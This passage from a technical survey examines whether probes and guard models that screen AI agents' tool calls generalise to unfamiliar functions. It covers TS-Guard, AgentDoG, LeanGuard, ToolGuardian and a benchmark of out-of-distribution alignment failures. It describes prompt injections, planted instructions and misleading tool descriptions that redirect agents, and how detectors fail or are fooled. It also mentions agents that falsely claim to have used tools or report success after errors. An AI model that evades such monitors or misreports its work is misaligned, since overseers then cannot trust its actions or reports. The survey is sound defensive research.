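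Accuracy exaggerates how good the probe is, but it also hides that the probe learnt something. The three shares in the last column average 73.8%, while always answering "low" would give 33.3%. It is harder to tell what the probe learnt, because Tatsat and Shater tested it on new calls but do not describe a split that kept the test functions out of the training data. Each function determines its own label, so the probe could have picked the right label by identifying which function the agent was about to call, without detecting danger at all.

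Tatsat and Shater argue that the probe picks up an action's likely consequences from the context, because many of its strongest features respond to passwords, logins and accounts rather than to function names alone. However, the high-risk functions include `getusertoken`, `registeruser`, `modifypassword` and `forgotpassword`, so a probe that had only learnt to recognise those functions would probably rely on the same features.

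The team also ran the probe, without retraining, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark with other functions. It labelled the risk correctly for 46.6% of calls with GPT-OSS and 43.7% with Gemma. Simpler probes that read the activations directly fell from 94.0% to 52.2% with GPT-OSS and from 96.3% to 52.9% with Gemma. Memorising the training tools would produce results like these, but BFCL also presents its tasks in a different format. The team also had to use rough rules to sort BFCL's functions into the three risk levels, so some of the disagreement may come from the labels.

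In one BFCL session, the probe rated all five share-trading calls high risk, even `get_order_details` and `get_account_info`, which only read data. Five calls are too few to establish a pattern.

A second probe in the same work, which predicts whether the agent needs to call a function at all, did better on the new dataset. Its accuracy rose from 75.3% on Nemotron to 87.7% on BFCL with GPT-OSS, and from 71.4% to 77.7% with Gemma. A different mix of cases could explain the increase. Even so, a probe can still read some information from an agent's activations when the functions are new, and the probe that did worse was the one whose labels came from the functions themselves.

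### Probes that look for mistakes

Other probes look for incorrect calls instead of risky ones. A call with a misspelt city name is incorrect but probably harmless, and a call that commits theft can be correct. These probes' results therefore don't measure safety, but shortcuts can inflate them in the same way.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 750 BFCL problems each and fitted probes to the activations at the last token of each call. It reports AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen incorrect call higher than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study excluded four models that made too many errors, and most of the probes for the remaining models scored above 0.80.

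The team put 70% of the calls in the training set and 30% in the test set, with the same proportion of errors in both. This split holds out individual calls but not whole functions. It also makes programming language a strong shortcut for detecting errors, because the models made far more of them in Java and JavaScript than in Python. Qwen3-8B, for instance, solved 96% of the 600 Python problems but only 61% of the 150 others. The published figures imply that a detector using only whether a problem was in Python would have an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.79, depending on the model. The probes generally did better, but they beat this shortcut by much less than they beat guessing. Scoring each language separately would remove the shortcut.

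Yeats and colleagues do have evidence against the narrowest kind of memorising. They trained probes on some types of error, such as wrong values and missing parameters, and tested them on others, such as wrong data types and invented function names. Many of the probes still scored above 0.75, and those on larger models did better. They conclude that the probes detect something general about incorrect calls. But the programming language could have helped here too, and the test does not show whether the probes work on new functions.

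Probes that rank calls well can still flag many correct ones. When set to catch 90% of the errors, probes on models with 70 billion parameters flagged about 34% of correct calls on average, and those on models with about 8 billion flagged 50 to 60%.

*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* trained probes on ordinary sessions in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. It then tested them on tasks that were absent from training, with and without attacks, but the functions stayed the same. The probes were again trained to predict correctness.

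In ordinary sessions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70 for the three models tested. For Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC fell from 0.695 to 0.431 under a "system override" attack, so the probe tended to give correct actions higher error scores than incorrect ones. A much simpler measure, the model's average uncertainty about each token as it wrote the call, still reached 0.758. This measure needs no training examples, so it cannot memorise training tools.

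The collapse was limited to Qwen2.5-14B under system override, which accounted for all six significant results among 72 statistical comparisons between probes and simpler measures. The same probe did slightly better under prompt injection (0.702) and tool poisoning (0.731) than in ordinary sessions. But the collapse happened on familiar functions, so a detector can fail on attacks against new functions for reasons unrelated to the functions being new.

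### Agents that group calls by application

Shortcuts can also affect the activations that a probe reads. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications with 473 functions. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and rewarded the agents for completing tasks. When they plotted the activations for one agent's calls, calls to the same application lay close together even if they did different things, but calls that did the same thing in different applications, such as `amazon.search_products` and `spotify.search_songs`, lay far apart.

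A detector that used such activations might learn more easily that calls to a particular payment app are risky than that moving money is risky. It could then miss a theft through another app. However, points that are far apart in a plot can still share a feature that a classifier could use, and Fang and colleagues did not test a risk detector.

The team held out functions by keeping all tasks that needed Amazon or Gmail out of training. The larger agent completed 70.8% of tasks that used only familiar applications and 61.2% of those that needed Amazon or Gmail. The smaller agent completed 58.3% and 56.8%. The larger agent's drop could be due to memorising, but it could also be because the Amazon and Gmail tasks were harder. Four models that the team hadn't trained on AppWorld, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also did worse on those tasks, by 3 to 15 points.

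The grouping by application is also avoidable. The team assigned each training function to one of 14 classes, such as transferring money, deleting something or sending a message. Their training method made the activations for calls in the same class more similar. Success on the Amazon and Gmail tasks rose to 70.0% for the larger agent and 64.8% for the smaller one. Success on familiar applications also rose, so the gain wasn't specific to new functions. Developers could try the same approach with a risk detector, which might benefit from training with classes such as "transfers money" that apply across applications.

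### Whether larger detectors memorise too

Most of this evidence comes from small probes, and the rest from agents. A linear probe adds up weighted activations and can't work through a function's description step by step. Its failures show that a detector can score highly by memorising, but not that every detector does so. The STUN-Bench retrievers, for example, differed widely in how much they relied on exposure to the test tools.

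Wang and colleagues' own results are good evidence for this reply. They asked one model from each of the three families directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were right 96.5 to 100% of the time, including on the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts that the probes had mostly missed. The models could recognise the harm, but the probes trained on their activations hadn't learnt to use that ability. Both datasets were public before the models came out, so some of the prompts may have been in the pretraining data, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

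Larger detectors may also have this problem. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that checks each of an agent's calls, and sorts the guard's errors by cause. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of the false alarms (134 cases). A detector that judged calls by function name would make this mistake. Among the unsafe cases the guard missed, 17.5% involved a misunderstanding of what a tool does or the use of a malicious tool.

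These counts fit the memorising view but don't establish it. A guard might interpret a payment function correctly and still flag a harmless payment because of uncertainty about the recipient. The 43.6% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the safe calls used sensitive tools. If most of them did, the guard may have been no more likely to flag safe calls to sensitive tools than safe calls to other tools.

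A tester would have to measure a large guard's transfer gap to find out whether it memorises. The result would be most informative for guards that write an analysis first, such as TS-Guard from Mou and colleagues, because they can at least use a new function's description.

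## The case that detectors can judge tools they have never seen

A person can recognise a fraudulent payment on a bank website they have never used. The case for detectors on new functions rests on language models having a similar ability. Suppose an agent falls for the altered electricity bill but pays through `settle_invoice`, which the detector has never seen. If the schema shows that the function makes payments and takes amounts in cents, the detector can interpret the call and recognise the theft from the history and the request, as it would with `send_payment`, without relying on the function's name.

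The case is strongest for malicious requests and planted instructions, which a detector can spot in the request and the history. To spot harmful functions and dangerous arguments, the detector also needs the schema. The case therefore applies only to detectors that receive all three inputs and can reason about them.

### How TS-Guard learns

Mou and colleagues designed TS-Guard, a detector built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, around this argument. After its written analysis, it outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the request is malicious and for whether an attack led to the call. It then rates the call as 0 (safe), 0.5 (controversial or potentially unsafe) or 1 (clearly unsafe).

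Training rewards all three answers equally:

reward = 1 − ⅓ × (request wrong) − ⅓ × (attack wrong) − ⅓ × (rating wrong)

Each bracket is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if right. For the theft through the electricity bill, the correct answers are "no", "yes" and 1. A detector that wrongly attributes the theft to the user and reports no attack, but still rates the call 1, earns only a third of the reward. Training therefore favours a correct rating given for the right reason, although it never grades the written analysis.

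Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model writes 16 answers to each example, and training makes the answers that score above average more likely. Rewarding only the harm rating lowered F1 and increased false alarms. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, both alone and followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone generalised best. They suggest that supervised training left the model's outputs too uniform for reinforcement learning to improve them much. It lowered the outputs' entropy, a measure of their variety, from 0.74 to 0.61. This may explain why the combination did worse, but it isn't evidence that supervised training made the model memorise functions.

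The training set has 2,193 calls. Of these, 673 come from AgentAlign, a dataset of harmful and harmless tasks with 7,485 tools. The other 1,520 come from three of the ten domains in Agent Security Bench (ASB): academic search, autonomous driving and system administration. The test set has three parts:

- 5,237 calls from the other seven ASB domains, which include finance, medicine and law
- 731 calls from AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 malicious and 176 harmless tasks and 104 tools
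- 1,220 calls from AgentDojo, which has 70 tools

Only the ASB part shares a source with the training data. The team split the data by dataset and domain, but did not group equivalent functions first.

### TS-Guard's scores

The main results use Mou and colleagues' strict mode, which counts a rating or label of 0.5 as unsafe. Each cell below gives recall, then the false-positive rate, which was calculated from the published scores.

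| Detector | ASB, other domains | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 94% / 4% | 97% / 46% | 89% / 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 84% / 78% | 90% / 88% | 99% / 78% |
| GPT-4o | 60% / 29% | 96% / 78% | 100% / 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% / 9% | 46% / 23% | 92% / 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% / 8% | 81% / 18% | 22% / 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8% / 3% | 85% / 31% | 2% / 1% |
| ShieldAgent | 52% / 37% | 96% / 91% | 97% / 54% |
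| Safiron | 33% / 31% | 32% / 17% | 56% / 23% |

TS-Guard has the highest F1 on all three parts, with 94.8% on ASB (next best 63.0%), 90.2% on AgentHarm (next best 86.4%) and 86.2% on AgentDojo (next best 72.3%). The comparison with untrained Qwen2.5-7B is the most informative, because it is the same model as TS-Guard and ran with the same prompt. The specialised guards ran with their own prompts, and some were designed to moderate chat.

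The AgentDojo result is the best evidence in this study that what a detector learns can carry over to new functions. Before training, the model flagged almost everything. Training it on other datasets cut its false-positive rate from 78% to 7% and lowered recall by only ten points. A detector that only matched function names would do poorly here, because the attacks call ordinary functions such as `send_email` with harmful arguments. The trained model, TS-Guard, probably learnt to check whether a call served the user or the attacker.

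Still, the 352 unsafe AgentDojo calls come from only 27 attack goals, so they amount to far fewer than 352 independent tests. Mou and colleagues also excluded calls that served an attacker but changed nothing, such as looking up recent transactions, because their effects were ambiguous. The remaining unsafe calls all change something, while many of the safe ones probably only read data. A detector could therefore tell some safe calls from unsafe ones just by checking whether they change anything. In use, it would also have to judge calls like the excluded ones, which may be the first step in a theft.

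The AgentDojo result also depends heavily on the threshold. In loose mode, which counts 0.5 as safe, TS-Guard's recall falls from 89% to 53%. AgentDojo has no calls labelled 0.5, so the whole drop comes from the 129 of its 352 unsafe calls that TS-Guard rated 0.5. GPT-4o does much better in loose mode, with a recall of 99%, a false-positive rate of 21% and an F1 of 79.1%, compared with an F1 of 68.3% for TS-Guard. GPT-4o was not trained on TS-Bench, so this supports the view that a general model can judge new functions by reading about them, and weakens the claim that TS-Guard's special training is what makes this possible.

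### What the other two test sets measure

The ASB scores are the weakest of the three pieces of evidence for transfer, even though they look like the strongest. ASB labels each call according to which function the agent calls. Openly malicious attack functions get 1, other attack functions get 0.5, and normal functions get 0. In strict mode, a detector therefore only needs to recognise attack functions.

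A detector may not need to understand a function to judge it. In the examples that Mou and colleagues print from the psychology domain, the attack functions are `DestructiveMaintenance` and `DataRetrieval`, and the normal ones are `therapy_guide` and `mental_health_tracker`. If the other domains follow the same naming style, a detector could learn to flag names with capital letters and accept names with underscores, which would also work on names it had never seen. The printed examples also introduce the attacker's request with stock phrases. If these phrases recur across domains, a detector trained on three domains could recognise them in the other seven.

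The three-part reward doesn't prevent this, because every attack function in ASB belongs to a prompt injection. A detector that recognises the function's naming style can therefore get both the attack question and the rating right. Changing the naming style in the test data, without changing any function, would show how much of the 94% recall depends on it.

AgentHarm has the opposite problem. Every call that serves a malicious request is labelled 0.5 or 1, and every call that serves a harmless one is labelled 0. In strict mode, it therefore tests whether a detector can recognise a malicious request, and the function hardly matters. Two of the printed examples use the same image generator and posting function, one to make an educational nature video and the other to pass off a fake conversation between politicians as real.

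TS-Guard's F1 on AgentHarm is 90.2%, but a detector that flagged every call would score 83.6%, because 72% of the calls are unsafe. TS-Guard's balanced accuracy is 75.4%, below Qwen3Guard's 77.2% and Llama Guard 3's 81.7%. Those two are chat moderators, and their strong results support the claim that a malicious request is recognisable whatever functions the agent has. But TS-Guard flagged 95 of the 206 safe calls, which would make it hard to use on similar work.

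Mou and colleagues report no score for new calls to the training functions, so TS-Guard's transfer gap is unknown. Even its strong AgentDojo result could be a large drop from its performance on familiar functions.

### Whether similar tools carry similar errors

To check that their training and test data were separate, Mou and colleagues embedded each test sample's tool descriptions and found the most similar training sample. The table gives the average similarity to the closer training dataset.

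| Test set | Closer training dataset | Average similarity | TS-Guard's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | AgentAlign | 0.819 | 75.4% |
| AgentDojo | AgentAlign | 0.793 | 91.1% |
| ASB, other domains | ASB | 0.759 | 94.9% |

No test sample had a similarity of 0.9 or more to any training sample, which the team takes as evidence that nothing had leaked. That rules out copied tool lists, but the limit is lenient for a test of new functions. `settle_invoice` would count as new despite its 0.86 similarity to `send_payment`. The comparison also uses whole samples, which usually list several available functions, so a test function could appear in the training data alongside different functions without producing a high similarity.

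TS-Guard does worst on AgentHarm and best on ASB, the exact reverse of the order expected if distance from the training data were the main cause of errors. Three datasets with different labelling rules can't show that distance is unimportant, but they show that it is a poor predictor of which test will be hard.

This matters for a mathematical version of the argument, which tries to guarantee a detector's performance on a new function from its performance on a similar one. Let f be the new function, g a training function and d(f, g) the distance between their descriptions. If a detector's error rate changes smoothly with distance, then for some constant L:

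error(f) ≤ error(g) + L × d(f, g)

Suppose the detector misclassifies 5% of calls to `send_payment`. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.14, its error rate on `settle_invoice` is at most 5% + 7% = 12%. A developer could use such a bound to decide which new functions need separate testing.

The inequality holds only if L is large enough for every pair of functions. The descriptions of a function that deletes a draft and one that deletes a database may differ by a single word, so the distance between them might be only 0.05. A detector that has learnt to treat deletion as routine might have an error rate of 2% on drafts and 60% on databases. L must then be at least 0.58 ÷ 0.05 = 11.6, which raises the bound for `settle_invoice` to 167%. That bound is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A tester also can't measure L without data on the new functions, because an untested pair may require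 a larger L.

It would help to use a distance that compared the functions' effects, such as whether an action can be undone and how much it can destroy, but someone would have to supply that information for every function. The failure of the bound still doesn't refute the wider argument, because a language model can understand that a database matters more than a draft even when an embedding puts them close together.

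### A test with separate tool libraries

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory came much closer to testing on truly held-out tools. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a family of guard models that read the record of a complete agent session, called a trajectory, and classify whether any step was unsafe. The laboratory generated more than 100,000 training sessions using about 10,000 tools, drawn mainly from ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, another public collection. Its test set, ATBench, uses a separate library of 2,292 tool definitions that does not overlap with the training tools.

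The design also makes memorizing tool names less useful to a detector. When planning a session, the pipeline chooses the safety outcome and samples the candidate tools in parallel, so a tool's name should carry little information about the label. The test set is balanced, with 250 safe and 250 unsafe sessions.

The smallest guard, built from the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, labelled 92.8% of the test sessions correctly, up from 61.6% before training. Recall rose from 53% to 96%, and the false-positive rate fell from 30% to 10%. The guard also improved from 68.4% to 91.8% on R-Judge and from 60.9% to 80.4% on ASSE-Safety, two benchmarks by other teams, which it could not have done if it had only memorised its training tools.

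However, the training and test sessions come from the same generation pipeline, so new tools can appear in familiar kinds of story, with the same sorts of attack and the same style of agent response. The pipeline also adds a summary of the safety outcome to each session. If the guards saw these summaries, they could have learned during training to rely on them. The untrained model's 61.6% suggests that any such summaries didn't make the answer obvious. *AgentDoG* reports no score for new sessions with the training tools, so its transfer gap is unknown too.

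Detecting a harmful call in a finished session is also easier in one respect than deciding whether to block it before it runs, because the record can include the call's result and what the agent did next.

A later edition of the benchmark shows how much the first result depended on the test. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) doubled the benchmark to 1,000 sessions. The new sessions are longer, averaging about 3,950 tokens instead of 1,520, and some contain delayed triggers, where an early step becomes dangerous only several turns later. *StepGuard* also evaluates on ATBench, which *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) groups with TraceSafe, another benchmark of complete tool-calling sessions. The table compares accuracy on the two editions.

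| Model | 500 sessions | 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, built from Qwen3-4B | 92.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 61.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.6% | 59.2% |
| ShieldAgent | 76.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 76.4% |

Most of AgentDoG's loss came from false alarms. Its recall fell only from 96% to 89%, but its false-positive rate rose from 10% to about 61%. The benefit of its training shrank from 31 points of accuracy to eight. New tools can't be the whole cause, because the first edition's tools were new to it too. Qwen3-235B, which had none of AgentDoG's training, lost 25 points. Longer sessions and delayed triggers probably account for much of the drop. Even so, a guard that had learnt to judge tools in general should have kept more of its lead over the untrained model.

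The second edition is also less clearly a test on unseen tools. Li and colleagues drew part of its tool pool from ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, and their description doesn't mention excluding AgentDoG's training tools. They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,000 further sessions from their generator. These sessions were separate from the benchmark, but their tools were "independently sampled", so the same tool could appear in both. The result on R-Judge, which consists of real agent records, is better evidence. Accuracy there rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, so some of what the model learnt from artificial sessions was useful on real ones.

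*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter guard trained on only about 1,000 examples, selected from sessions with 5,973 tools and MCP servers. The laboratory chose them by estimating how far each example would push the model towards recognising risks, partly to avoid training on superficial patterns. The guard scored 72.4% on the larger ATBench, up from 45.9% before training. A version that also learnt to name the source of a risk, the agent's mistake and the resulting harm scored 78.4%, with a false-positive rate of 19% compared with the other version's 35%. This agrees with Mou and colleagues' finding that a detector does better when it also has to explain what went wrong.

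The description of AgentDoG 1.5's training data doesn't mention any separation between training and test tools, so these scores don't measure performance on unseen tools. The guard also reached 80.0% on sessions from Codex and 84.0% on sessions from OpenClaw, an agent that works across applications, after the laboratory had trained it further on sessions in those two formats. These results are good evidence that developers can adapt a guard with few resources, but we can infer little from them about how it would do without adaptation.

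General-purpose models may be stronger evidence for this side of the debate. On the 1,000 sessions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 76.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 73.7%, about level with the best specialised guards, though neither was trained as a guard for this pool. Their pretraining data may have included some of the public tools, but that would hardly help them identify which of these newly generated sessions were unsafe. The results also show that reading has limits, as GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe sessions but flagged 40% of the safe ones.

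### When the description is wrong

A detector that judges a new function by its description relies on that description being correct. Suppose the schema for `settle_invoice` wrongly states that the amount is in cents, when the function takes euros. A call with 12000 then looks like the right payment for a 120-euro bill, but the company pays 12,000 euros. A detector that reads the schema better will pass this call more confidently. A detector that had seen the function's past calls and their results would be more likely to catch the mistake.

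Attackers can write misleading descriptions on purpose. In one ASB example, `DataRetrieval` is described as giving secure access to psychological data for research "while ensuring data protection", but the attacker uses it to obtain a named patient's records. The description doesn't reveal the attack. A detector can still catch it by comparing the call with the user's request, which was only for advice on communication and relationships. Detection would be much harder if the user had asked for something involving patient data.

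ATBench includes sessions in which someone has altered a tool's description, or in which a tool does something harmful that it doesn't disclose. Li and colleagues asked models to name the source of the risk in each unsafe session. GPT-5.4 did so correctly in 73.8% of the cases with a malicious user. For tools with hidden harmful behaviour, AgentDoG was correct in 24.0% of cases, and the other three models in the comparison, including GPT-5.4, scored close to zero. A model may still flag a session correctly without identifying the cause. In one example with an altered description, all four models classified the session as unsafe, but most attributed the risk to something other than the tool. The damage was visible in the finished record, whereas a detector that has to decide before the call runs would need to find the problem in the description.

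Masking function names during training could stop a risk detector from memorising them, though the dependence on descriptions also complicates this remedy. Hammer, a family of function-calling models from 2024, was trained with function masking, which replaces the names of functions and parameters with meaningless strings so that the model has to choose functions by their descriptions. If `send_payment` appears under a different random name each time, a detector trained this way can't learn that the name itself is dangerous.

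But the name is sometimes the part of a schema that describes the function most accurately. The description of `DestructiveMaintenance` in ASB is about managing critical data and keeping it intact during updates, and only its last two words, "without detection", are suspicious. A detector trained with masked names might learn to ignore the word "destructive". Masking names in only some training examples would let it use both the name and the description, and examples in which the name, the description and the function's real effect conflict would teach it not to rely completely on any one of them.

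## The case for rules and novelty alarms when a tool is unfamiliar

A company that adds `settle_invoice` can write down what the function does and check each call against rules about that effect, or it can treat the function as unknown and withhold approval until someone has examined it. Neither option depends on how a detector scores the new function, so it matters less whether the detector memorised its training tools.

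When a tool is unfamiliar, trusting the detector can be worse than relying on rules or novelty alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that hid a growing share of the 103 tool names in the training data. As more names were hidden, the AUROC of a neural network that used them fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while a simpler detector that ignored tools stayed at 0.830. With about half the tools unknown, using the names no longer gave any advantage, and thresholds were also less reliable.

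### Rules about effects

For one rule to cover functions with different names and units, someone has to translate each function into a common description of what it does. Several recent systems call this translation a contract. For the two payment functions, it could look like this:

```
send_payment(recipient, amount, memo)        ->  pay(recipient, amount in euros)
settle_invoice(payee_id, value_cents, note)  ->  pay(payee_id, value_cents / 100 in euros)
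```

A rule about `pay` now covers both functions, because the contracts put their calls into a standard form before anything judges them. The rule states who may pay whom, up to what amount and after which confirmation:

| Condition | Rule | Real electricity bill | Altered bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | The bookkeeping agent | Met | Met |
| Payee | Account 40-771-882 | Met | Not met |
| Amount | At most 150 euros | Met | Met |
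| Confirmation | User approved this payee and amount in the last ten minutes | Met | Not met |

This rule stops the theft without anyone having to spot the planted line in the bill, and it works the first time an agent calls `settle_invoice`. But it also stops an honest payment to a new supplier until someone permits that supplier. If a contract gave the wrong unit, the rule would produce wrong results, just as a detector can when its schema is wrong.

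*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such permissions, adds two safeguards. Its monitor rejects any call with an argument that the contract doesn't declare, so an agent can't add a second payee in an undocumented field. Each effect must also fall within the user's permissions and a separate limit for the application. If the user allows two payments but the application's limit is one, the second payment fails.

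### LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested this approach on a large scale. Their system, LeanGuard, checks every proposed call against rules in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. It decides as follows:

allow = at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies, and no check ends in an error

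Under the last condition, LeanGuard blocks a call if a fact it needs is missing. It takes these facts from the application's own records, so a planted note claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect. A confirmation covers one exact action and works only once. The team proved that the program always decides as the formal rules require, but no proof can show that people wrote the right rules or described the functions correctly.

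Sankar and colleagues sort violations into five kinds. The payment examples here are illustrations. The counts are for calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. One call can count under several kinds.

| Kind of violation | Example with `settle_invoice` | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | The amount is missing | 551 |
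| State incompatibility | The invoice is already paid | 157 |
| Temporal incompatibility | The agent hasn't opened the invoice yet | 411 |
| Authorisation failure | No permission covers the payee | 572 |
| Policy prohibition | Company policy forbids the payment even with approval | 313 |

Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. Without a guard, they made at least 33 forbidden calls that ran and changed something. With LeanGuard, they made none, but this follows from the design, since the same rules define a violation and block it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard refused calls without giving a reason. When it named the broken rule and gave a hint, average success was 70.9%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, but success on the shop's tasks fell by 7.9 points.

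The team also ran TS-Guard, the detector from Mou and colleagues, on these tasks. Forbidden calls took effect in 1.6% of sessions, compared with 2.0% without a guard, a difference that could also be due to chance. Most of the forbidden calls it let through broke rules about order or state, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer. Such a call looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the company's policy, so even a detector that interpreted new functions perfectly could miss it.

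A second benchmark, DTap, tests agents with harmless tasks and two types of prompt injection. Direct attacks come in the prompt itself, and indirect ones are planted in data that the agent reads. Here the rules had a much higher cost:

| | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

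In this test, LeanGuard had permissions only for reading data, so it blocked nearly every harmless task that required a booking, a trade or an email. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely change anything, agents completed as many tasks as before (75%), and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A company that gave its agents the permissions they need would block fewer harmless tasks, but would probably also let more attacks through. The DTap results don't show how large either change would be.

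Missing descriptions caused little of the loss. Agents completed 1,918 harmless tasks only without LeanGuard. Of these, 992 were medical tasks in which LeanGuard refused to register the patient. Another 810 first ran into a missing permission or approval, and only 67 first ran into a function whose effect LeanGuard couldn't determine.

Such functions appear more often among the blocked calls. In attack sessions outside the medical domain, 13% of the 24,461 blocked calls had effects that LeanGuard couldn't fully model. Some went to functions without a reviewed contract, such as `trade_option`, and a person could fix that by writing one. Others are harder to fix, because a function can be well known and still have effects that no contract states in advance. Across all sessions, nearly half of the unmodelled calls ran general shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A further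 835 were share orders without a price, so LeanGuard couldn't calculate how much money they would spend.

Rules about calls also can't prevent harm done in words. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite it. The harm came from the agent's reply, which, for example, gave a false bill amount or asked for passport details under a pretext.

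### Working out what a new function does

LeanGuard's DTap rules rely on 199 contracts that people reviewed. Requiring a reviewed contract is reasonable for `settle_invoice`, because the company wrote the function and knows what it does. A function from a public server is harder to describe, since its author may be careless or hostile.

ToolGuardian (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) is a system that collects four kinds of evidence about a tool before admitting it. It starts with the tool's description, which it treats as untrusted. It then records the tool's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. Next, it runs the tool with imitation services and records what the tool reads, sends and changes. Finally, it analyses the source code, if available, for behaviour that the trial run didn't trigger. For `settle_invoice`, a trial run with an imitation bank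 would reveal both the units and any second payment.

The system turns this evidence into facts, including any mismatch between a tool's stated behavior and what it did. It then applies logical rules to reject the tool, admit it, or admit it with restrictions. One example rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network.

Ravindran and Deochake tested eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants that kept the original descriptions. The table shows how the decisions changed as the rules received more evidence.

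| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Plus system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus trial run | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones, because the malicious tools had copied the harmless tools' descriptions. This is direct evidence that any detector that judges a new function by its schema is weak. But more information about a tool didn't always improve the decisions. The rules rejected a harmless administrative tool after its source code showed that it could run programs and capture the screen. They never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions.

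A language model given the same facts as the rules, including those from the trial run, did equally well (an F1 of 0.86), although sixteen tools are too few for precise error rates. The evidence about a tool's effects may therefore matter more than whether rules or a model makes the decision. A risk detector could receive the same evidence alongside the schema.

ToolGuardian also checks individual calls against the current task, because two calls that are acceptable on their own can be harmful together. For example, an agent that reads customer records and then updates a public project page could leak the records. The full set of rules made no mistakes in 20 test scenarios. A version without the rules about combinations wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. Ravindran and Deochake wrote the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect score shows that the rules worked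 as intended but doesn't show whether they would cover an unfamiliar workflow.

Contracts also go out of date. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a tool can start sending data to a new recipient without any change to its interface. For an outside service whose code is hidden, it suggests doing trial runs, tracking outgoing data, checking what the service returns and marking uncertain effects as uncertain. It also proposes comparing versions so that a person has to review only new effects. Even with these measures, somebody has to maintain the contracts for as long as the company uses the functions.

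### Noticing that a function is new

If nobody has written a contract for a function, the system can at least detect that without machine learning, using a list of approved functions that records each one's server and schema. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking that a function exists before applying any permission rule, because agents sometimes call functions that were never registered, and a contract checker has no contract to apply to those calls.

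Rules can handle calls to unknown functions without refusing them all. *ToolContractGate* (2026) has four possible decisions (block, review, warn and allow) and applies the strictest result from any of its checks. A company could send calls to new functions for review if the functions only read data and block calls to those that delete it, provided it knows which functions read and which delete.

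A list can't show that an agent is using a familiar function in an unfamiliar way. To detect this, developers can use a novelty detector, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. Two common measures are Mahalanobis distance and perplexity.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of the training data, taking into account how much the data normally varies. Suppose that past payments average 100 euros with a standard deviation of 50, and that their memos average 20 characters with a standard deviation of 2. A payment of 200 euros with a 30-character memo is two standard deviations from the average in amount and five in memo length. If the two vary independently, its distance is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4, and the memo contributes most of it. In general:

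distance(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new point, μ is the average of the training data, and Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For language models, x is usually a list of activations.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

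A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model trained on ordinary safe conversations should find unusual ones harder to predict. But a few strange tokens barely change the perplexity of a long text. If the model gives 195 tokens a probability of one in four and five tokens a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is only about 4.6.

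### What MOOD found

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether such detectors help a safety classifier with kinds of failure it wasn't trained on. Their benchmark is called MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. They couldn't use existing classifiers, because developers have already trained those on huge collections of safety data, and it is hard to find a failure that is certainly new to them. Any such failure would also soon become training data for the next generation. The team therefore trained its own classifiers on 85,164 conversations chosen to exclude certain known failures, and used those failures as seven test sets:

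- Jailbreaks, in which the user disguises a harmful request
- Missing tools, in which the assistant claims to have used a function that doesn't exist or reports success after an error
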